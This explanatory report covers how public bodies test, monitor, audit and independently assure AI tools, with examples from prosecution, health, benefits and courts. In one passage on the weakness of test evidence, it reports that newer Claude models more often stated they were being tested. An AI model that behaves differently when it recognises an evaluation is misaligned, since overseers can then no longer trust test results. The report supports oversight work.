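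The team changes the tool's standing instructions so that every summary has a separate section, with page references, for evidence that helps the suspect. It then tests the new version on 400 fresh files. This time 20 of the tool's summaries have a material omission, compared with 34 of the officers'. Nine of the tool's summaries (2.25%) leave out something that helps the suspect, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Reviewers find no invented facts, though by the rule of three the true rate could be up to 0.75%. The service can release the tool, but only with this version of the model and these instructions, and only for this type of file.

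### Why a good average can mislead

The 5% omission rate comes from one summary of each file, and another attempt at the same file might produce a different result. The average also doesn't show whether the tool fails on the same files every time.

Two models with the same average accuracy can need different controls. Suppose two models both score 97%, but one always gets the same 3 questions in 100 wrong, while the other fails on a random 3% of tries. Staff can learn which questions the first model gets wrong and handle those themselves. The second model's errors follow no such pattern, and it has only a 74% chance of answering any given question correctly ten times in a row (0.97^10).

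Inconsistent outputs can also lead a public body to treat people unequally. Two people with the same facts could ask a benefits chatbot the same question and get different answers. An officer who dislikes one summary could keep asking for another until a more convenient version appears. The prosecution service could measure this inconsistency by producing five summaries of each of 100 files. If 5 files have a material omission in their first summary but 14 have one in at least one of their five, testing each file only once understates how many are at risk of a material omission.

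An average also applies only to the kind of material in the test, so a result from typed files may be a poor guide to performance on files full of photographs and handwritten notes. Test evidence is weaker still if a model can recognise a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that newer Claude models more often stated that they were being tested.

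### Updates and monitoring

Boban wants teams to retest whenever the data, the model release or the surrounding software changes. For the summary tool, retesting takes less time than the original test. If two prosecutors each spent 90 minutes per file listing the material facts in 400 files, the lists took 1,200 hours. The facts in a file stay the same when the model changes, so the team can reuse the lists. Checking a new summary against an existing list might take ten minutes, or about 67 hours for all 400. The team should replace some files every year, because people who keep adjusting the instructions to pass the same test will eventually fit the tool to those files.

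The service also needs time to run the retest before an update reaches its staff. Its contract could require the supplier to announce each new version and keep the old one running for 60 days. The Ministry of Justice requires supplier contracts to uphold its governance principles, for example by having the supplier provide a model factsheet or allow audits, and a right to advance notice would be just as useful.

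Problems can also appear without an update, for instance if police start to send longer files, so the service checks 50 randomly chosen live summaries each month. If 5% of summaries have a material omission, it should find two or three in the sample. If it finds seven or more, it stops using the tool and retests it. At the 5% rate, this would cause a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the true rate had risen to 15%, the check would have a 64% chance of detecting the rise in the first month and an 87% chance within two months.

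Boban also suggests recording how often staff overrule a system, and notes that a high rate may mean poor performance or a lack of trust. A low rate is also ambiguous, because staff may have stopped checking. They may also lose the skill to check, a risk that Boban advises organisations to assess. The prosecution service could ask officers to keep writing one summary in ten, to maintain their skills and keep the human comparison up to date.

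Agents need tighter limits, because their mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. Errors also build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 67% of the time, if the errors are independent. How quickly staff can stop an agent also matters. If it changes 30 benefit claims a minute and staff need ten minutes to stop it, it can damage 300 claims. An agency could let the agent prepare changes for an officer to approve, and keep the old version of every record so staff can restore it.

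### Assurance cases that use live data

An assurance case written at launch soon goes out of date if the model, the files and the staff all change. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which link the claims in a case to data from the system in use. For the summary tool, the monthly check would support the claim about material omissions. When the count reaches seven, the claim loses its support, and a named official has to stop the tool. If the supplier's version number no longer matches the tested one, every claim that rests on the old test is immediately in doubt.

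An assurance case like this can miss problems that its measures don't cover. Counting omissions in approved summaries, for example, would not reveal that a detective was asking the same model how to justify a decision. Someone still has to reread the whole argument from time to time and ask staff what they now use the tool for.

### Machine-generated evidence in court

In May 2025 the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a draft of a general federal rule on machine output, Rule 707, for comment. The rule would have applied the usual test for expert evidence to machine output offered without an expert witness: enough data, a reliable method, and a reliable application of that method to the case. The argument for it is that nobody can cross-examine software, so a party should not escape the test by leaving out the expert.

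The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Association for Justice, for one, objected that the proposed rule was too broad. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the delay to worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. It describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

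Under a rule like this, a party would have to produce roughly the kind of evaluation done for the summary tool, for the right task and the right version. England's presumption that computers work correctly requires no such evaluation unless someone first raises a doubt.

Two court judgments from September 2026 concerned documents that presented AI-written words as a person's own. In *R v Gibson*, a police officer had given Copilot a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with the stated goal of a higher sentence. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the judges called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" and said that police must never write witness statements like this. The appeal on this point still failed, because the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and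 relied only on facts from the interview. A test for invented facts might also have passed the statement, since it drew on what the victim had said and the fault lay in the officer's request.

In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona judge watched an AI video in which a dead man appeared to forgive his killer. The words were his sister's. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes the video as a presumed first for US courts. The judge called it genuine and sentenced the killer to ten and a half years. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that the appeal court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence, because the video presented imagined statements as the victim's own and the judge had relied on it. Everyone knew the video was artificial, but the court held that disclosure did not cure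 the problem. This should concern public bodies that treat a label on AI-generated content as a sufficient safeguard.

The use of AI does not automatically end a case. In another English prosecution, a judge halted the trial because a complainant had used AI, and declared that the defendant could not have a fair trial. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision and ordered a retrial, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use*. The court encouraged lawyers on both sides to explore in future every way the trial process could deal with any unfairness.

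Dolan and Hill suggest changing the declaration that witnesses sign so that it confirms the statement is their own and not the product of AI. This would catch careless use, but an officer trying to manipulate a sentence might sign anyway. Records are a stronger safeguard. The Ministry of Justice plans to keep detailed logs of its AI systems' inputs and outputs, partly so that someone can check a particular output if a person challenges a decision. In *Gibson*, the instruction to Copilot showed what the officer had been trying to do, which the finished statement alone could not have proved.

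## Who should do the assuring, and what has it changed?

Public bodies carry out most of their own assurance. A hospital writes its own safety case, a Canadian department scores its own impact assessment, and an American agency decides whether its own software is high-impact. Researchers, auditors and journalists have counted how often public bodies do this work, and most of the results are poor.

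### How often public bodies do what is required

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough count, based on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, 204 of which replied. The researchers asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many had the two safety case reports that NHS standards require, one from the supplier and one from the organisation itself. Among the tools with usable answers, 17% had both reports, 13% had one and 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations said all their tools had both, and 16 had no assessment on record for any tool.

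The count covers all digital tools that affect care, not only AI. A missing report doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. The researchers seem to have reached their headline figure of more than 10,000 unassured tools by applying the 70% to all 14,747 tools they counted, although they could calculate full compliance for only about 9,300.

The same survey suggests why compliance is so low. In a follow-up analysis from August 2026, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, the average NHS trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers and reported about 107 tools. At 220 working days a year, that allows less than three days a year per tool, and many officers also have other duties. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to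 do both.

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found that 15 were incomplete or inaccurate. By 2025 the inventories listed more than 3,600 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, which meant they had to have safeguards such as testing and a way to appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Some of those safeguards may have existed but not been recorded.

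Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Response to the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard details for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
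| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Reclassified two Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one high-impact use in operation did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update and did not reply |

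An agency that relabels a system has no breach to report, just like one that switches it off. Some relabelling is reasonable, since a general office assistant may never influence a decision about anyone's rights. But Brookings also found that agencies moved 32 uses out of the strictest category between 2024 and 2025, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, and moved only eight into it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. A benefits office could make the same argument about its triage tool. Agencies also rebutted the presumption of high impact for 110 systems in the 2025 inventories, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial compilation.

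In the UK, central government departments and their associated public bodies have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2025. By April 2026 the register held 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Departments had met a target of publishing a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover tools that nobody had identified, or the associated public bodies. Police forces and councils do not have to publish records. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 bodies. Many high-risk systems that British campaigners knew about were still absent, according to *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without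 a full list of the tools that should be on the register.

Australia has a similar problem with a simpler requirement. Since February 2025, federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that, a year later, many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information.

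Canada's record is harder to judge. An early count in The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* found only 18 impact assessments published since 2019. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems, 86% of which were for internal use, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). These figures don't show how many assessments are missing, because the count of 18 is older than the register and assessments are required only for systems that help make administrative decisions. If each entry in the register stated whether an assessment was required and linked to it, anyone could count the missing ones.

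Das and colleagues also found that the register's entries describe what the software can do but include little about the judgement staff use, the training they need or how they handle uncertain results. They call this "visibility without contestability". Someone refused a permit might learn from the register that a tool exists, but not how an officer used it or how to challenge the decision.

### Does compliance improve anything?

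To show that assurance works, researchers would need evidence that it has prevented wrongful arrests, missed illnesses or unlawful debts, which even perfect compliance would not provide. Governments have mostly asked easier questions. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the UK's transparency records increase public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. People can trust a tool that makes poor decisions, so greater trust would not show that assurance had reduced these harms.

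The American deadline provides some evidence that a safeguard rule can stop systems. Veterans Affairs withdrew four of its 94 high-impact uses, but this is the agency's own account, and it is unclear whether those four were harmful or whether the agency would have dropped them anyway. Amsterdam's decision to end Smart Check and the rebuilding of the PATTERN risk tool are better documented. Both followed tests or reviews of how the system performed, which suggests that measuring performance has more effect than filling in forms. Two cases can't settle this, and researchers are more likely to hear about tests that led to a change than about tests that officials ignored.

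Comparing hospitals that have safety cases with those that don't would also mislead, because a well-run hospital probably has both better paperwork and fewer accidents. Because safety officers are scarce, assigning them by lottery would allow a fairer test. If the NHS could fund extra officers at only 40 of 80 willing trusts in the first year, it could draw the 40 at random. Researchers could then compare how many planted faults the trusts in each group found and fixed in test copies of their software.

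### Builder, user or outsider?

Each possible assessor has an advantage that the others lack.

| | The builder | The public body that uses the system | An independent outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How the model works | How staff use it, and on whom | How similar systems perform elsewhere |
| Conflict of interest | Wants to sell it | Wants its project to succeed | Wants the client's next contract |
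| Access | Complete, for the model | Its own cases, and the model if the contract allows | Whatever the others hand over, unless a law compels them |
| Cost | Lowest | Staff time | Highest, because the assessor starts from nothing |
| Liability | What the contract and product law impose | Answers in court to the people affected | Usually answers only to its client |

The argument for first-party assurance is that only the builder can fix many faults cheaply, before the system is released. Epic's sepsis alarm, which performed much worse at a Michigan hospital than the company had reported, is an argument against relying on it. Second-party assurance can catch problems that depend on the setting, such as those caused by the imaginary hospital's portable X-ray machines. But by the time the results arrive, the officials in charge have often announced the project and spent the money.

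Liability can also discourage honesty. If a team records a serious defect in writing, a claimant's lawyer may later obtain the record, so the team may describe the defect vaguely or report it by phone instead. An outside firm that fears being sued may qualify its report so heavily that it commits to almost nothing. Hiring an outside firm also does not transfer the public body's legal duties. After *Bridges*, a police force could not defend itself against an equality claim by saying that a consultant had approved the software.

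An outsider is also less independent if the organisation under review chooses and pays it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI, because a claim about fairness is much harder to recheck than a smoke reading. But governments could still have departments pay into a central fund, which a regulator would use to appoint and pay the assessors.

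### A third-party framework and its housing pilot

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, designed a process for outside assessors who understand AI but do not know the organisation. It has four parts:

- **A responsibility matrix.** This sets out how far each group should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth having to monitoring it in use. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the communities affected.
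- **An interview protocol.** The assessor finds a named person for each role and asks what that person did at each stage. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.
- **A maturity matrix.** The assessor rates each aspect of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for the process and the outcome.
- **A report template.** The assessor gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements.

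Rating the process and the outcome separately prevents a careful process from hiding a bad result. Suppose an assessor examines the disability triage tool from the benefits example. The team studied how officers already sort claims and got everyone's agreement to the change, so the assessor rates the process as industry-leading. But if sorting by hand still works better in every relevant way, the assessor rates the outcome as lagging.

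The lowest overall grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. This is sensible, because a supplier that refuses to cooperate gets a bad grade instead of no grade. Kim and colleagues also give every subcategory equal weight, which is more questionable for a public body. If the law does not allow a system, good ratings for its data and documentation should not improve its overall grade.

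The researchers tried the process at a public agency with more than 1,000 employees that was testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people for an hour or two each: three who had designed, built and deployed the tool, one leader and three end users. The most important finding was that one end user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but couldn't get concrete information. An agency in that position might know how accurately the model predicts need without knowing whether more of the right people end up housed.

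The interviews also showed how quickly an organisation loses knowledge of its own tools. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one user struggled to answer questions about early stages that had happened long before. The same user found the technical questions hard and doubted that people who need housing would understand them. The researchers did not test this, because they interviewed nobody who needed housing. That is a serious omission for a public service, since wrong decisions harm the people who need housing.

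The other pilot, of a document-tagging tool at a private company, shows why timing matters. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never put the tool into use. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one outside assessment should probably have it at the start, when the team is still deciding what problem to solve. That is good advice for avoiding useless projects, but an assessment that early could not have found the bias that appeared in Amsterdam's live pilot, so a high-stakes system needs a later one too.

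Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework and commented on it. Three had worked for large financial companies, two for a car maker and one for a non-profit, so none represented a public agency. Most found the framework complete and easy to learn. Two saw little risk of mistakes, but three thought assessors might lack skills or judge the same evidence differently. One expert found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose models. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

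Two of the experts also wanted the assessor to become a long-term partner who helps the organisation improve. That would make the advice more useful, but the next grade would be less trustworthy because the assessor would be judging changes it had recommended. Accountancy has the same conflict, and many countries restrict the consulting that auditors may do for the companies they audit.

Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. They did not collect the data, performance results or documents behind either tool, so the pilots tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They think proving the framework works would take a randomised study that follows organisations for years. They also warn that organisations could use the framework for show, and suggest publishing assurance reports regularly to make that harder. Funding came partly from PwC,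 which sells assurance, and from NIST, the US standards agency. A quicker next step would be to have two teams assess the same tool separately and compare their grades, to see how much a grade depends on the assessor rather than the tool.

These gaps are common in the field. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research by some of the same team, which found that about two-thirds of the tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

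### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The UK government wants private firms to supply more outside scrutiny. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of this market. The department thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI disappear. In a 2026 announcement, an industry representative predicted sixfold growth over a decade, about a third of the government's figure, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

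A buyer currently has no easy way to tell a good assessor from a bad one. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarises the options the government considered.

Certifying or registering people would give assessors a career path and buyers a qualification to look for. It would also require courses and examiners that mostly don't exist yet, in a subject that changes quickly. Certifying processes, such as a particular method of testing for bias, would make results more consistent and could work across borders. But similar schemes in cyber security proved slow and expensive for many firms, and a fixed method may soon be out of date. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service could instead accredit whole firms after checking their competence and impartiality. That would deal most directly with conflicts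 of interest, but it depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

The government decided to start by professionalising the people who do assurance. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it treats the other two options as longer-term goals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) describes professionalisation as a mix of training or certification, codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices.

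In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do preparatory work, initially for one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills, and a study of the information that assessors need from their clients. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group. The other founding members are the accreditation service, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two individual experts. techUK, which represents technology companies and runs the consortium's industry advisory group, expects any certification scheme to begin with AI auditors (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). No equivalent group was announced for benefit claimants, patients or prisoners.

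Better-trained assessors would help a council where nobody can question a supplier's figures. But they would have made little difference to the bias in police searches of the national database, or to Robodebt. In both cases, competent people had already found the problem but had no power to make anyone act on it, and a voluntary code would not have given them any.

Access to information may matter more than certificates. ICAEW's summary lists what assessors need to know, including the system's limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, and how the system is overseen and changed. The government suggested technical tools, standards and good-practice guides to help assessors get this information. A public body can go further and require it in the contract before buying a system. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, aimed mainly at the risks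 of highly capable AI.

Assurance is harder in defence and security because many systems are secret. An assessor may need a security clearance, which limits the choice of firms, and the public may never see the result. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) treats the sector separately from the general market. Publication can do little to correct problems in a secret system, so it matters even more that the assessor is independent and can reach someone with the power to stop the project.

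### Public bodies that check other public bodies

Governments already have national audit offices, which do not depend on a client's fee, usually have a legal right to see documents, and report to parliament. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies were using and found that only three met its basic requirements. In Britain, the National Audit Office revealed that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test its fraud model on only a few protected groups.

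However, an audit office can only embarrass a department, and DWP kept its model running. The National Audit Office also may not question the merits of government policy. It can report that a fraud model performs badly in bias tests, but not that the state should stop scoring claimants. Audits also tend to come after launch. Even so, an audit office could detect widespread understatement of risk by checking a small sample of self-assessments. Suppose departments complete 200 self-assessments a year and 40 of them seriously understate the risk. If auditors recheck 20 at random, they should find about four of those 40, and the chance of finding none is about 1%.

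Police ethics committees can act earlier. West Midlands Police and the region's police and crime commissioner set one up in 2019 to review the force's data projects. Its members come from outside the force, and it publishes its minutes. It can only advise, and the chief constable makes the final decision.

One of its cases was a tool to predict who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The Home Office funded the work, which West Midlands Police led for several forces. In 2020 the developers found a coding error in the training data. *Wired* reported that the team had claimed accuracy of up to 75%, and that the figure fell below 20% after the correction. The committee unanimously refused to support developing the tool further in that form, and police never used it in operations.

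This is a good example of a project stopping before it harmed anyone, but the committee deserves only part of the credit. The developers found the error themselves, and a tool that was wrong about four people in five might have failed without a committee. The committee mainly helped by making the team explain the problem to outsiders, in documents that reporters could read. Otherwise, the force might have quietly repaired the model and tried again.

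A regulator, unlike an advisory committee, can issue orders. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. It also ordered them to destroy most of the data. But a regulator can act only within its own area of law, and only on problems it knows about. The same office learned of the bias in the police database more than a year after police leaders did.

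A public body with a high-stakes system therefore needs several of these checks. The builder should supply test results, the public body should repeat the tests on its own cases, and an outsider that the public body did not choose should recheck a sample. Someone also needs the authority to act on the outsider's findings. If the system can put people in prison or cut off their income, that should be a regulator or a court, because the department running the project has too much to lose by stopping it.

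### Does assurance legitimise systems that should be refused?

Some critics think better assurance could make matters worse. A department that has completed an impact assessment, a bias test and an ethics review can present a system as responsible, and people who object to using the system at all then end up arguing about error rates. Das and colleagues worry that registers could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise".

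What happened after *Bridges* gives this some support. Liberty, which represented Ed Bridges, wanted a ban on police facial recognition. But South Wales Police could fix every fault the court found, and it later resumed live scanning with new rules and an independent test. From Liberty's point of view, the court had shown the police how to continue by demanding better assurance.

JUSTICE accepts in its framework that AI can improve the justice system, but it would reject a tool that serves none of the system's core aims without first measuring its accuracy. Defenders of assurance similarly reply to critics that a sound process always includes the option to stop, and they can point to Amsterdam and the West Midlands. They can also fairly argue that without assurance, departments would probably still buy the systems, and the public would know less about them.

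The reply is convincing only where organisations use that option. Each public body could publish how many AI proposals it received, changed and refused, with reasons. If a review board approves 60 proposals in a row, its true refusal rate is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. Teams might be dropping their bad ideas before they apply, or the board might be approving everything. Public bodies could test this directly by slipping in a few invented proposals with a fatal flaw, such as a debt scheme that relies on averaged income, and checking whether the board rejects them.

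Even a strict board can refuse a system only on grounds it is allowed to consider. An objection to the whole plan, such as the one from Amsterdam's clients' council, should therefore go, before anyone signs a contract, to someone who can cancel the project. Once the contract is signed, every month of careful testing adds to the money and reputation that officials would lose by cancelling.
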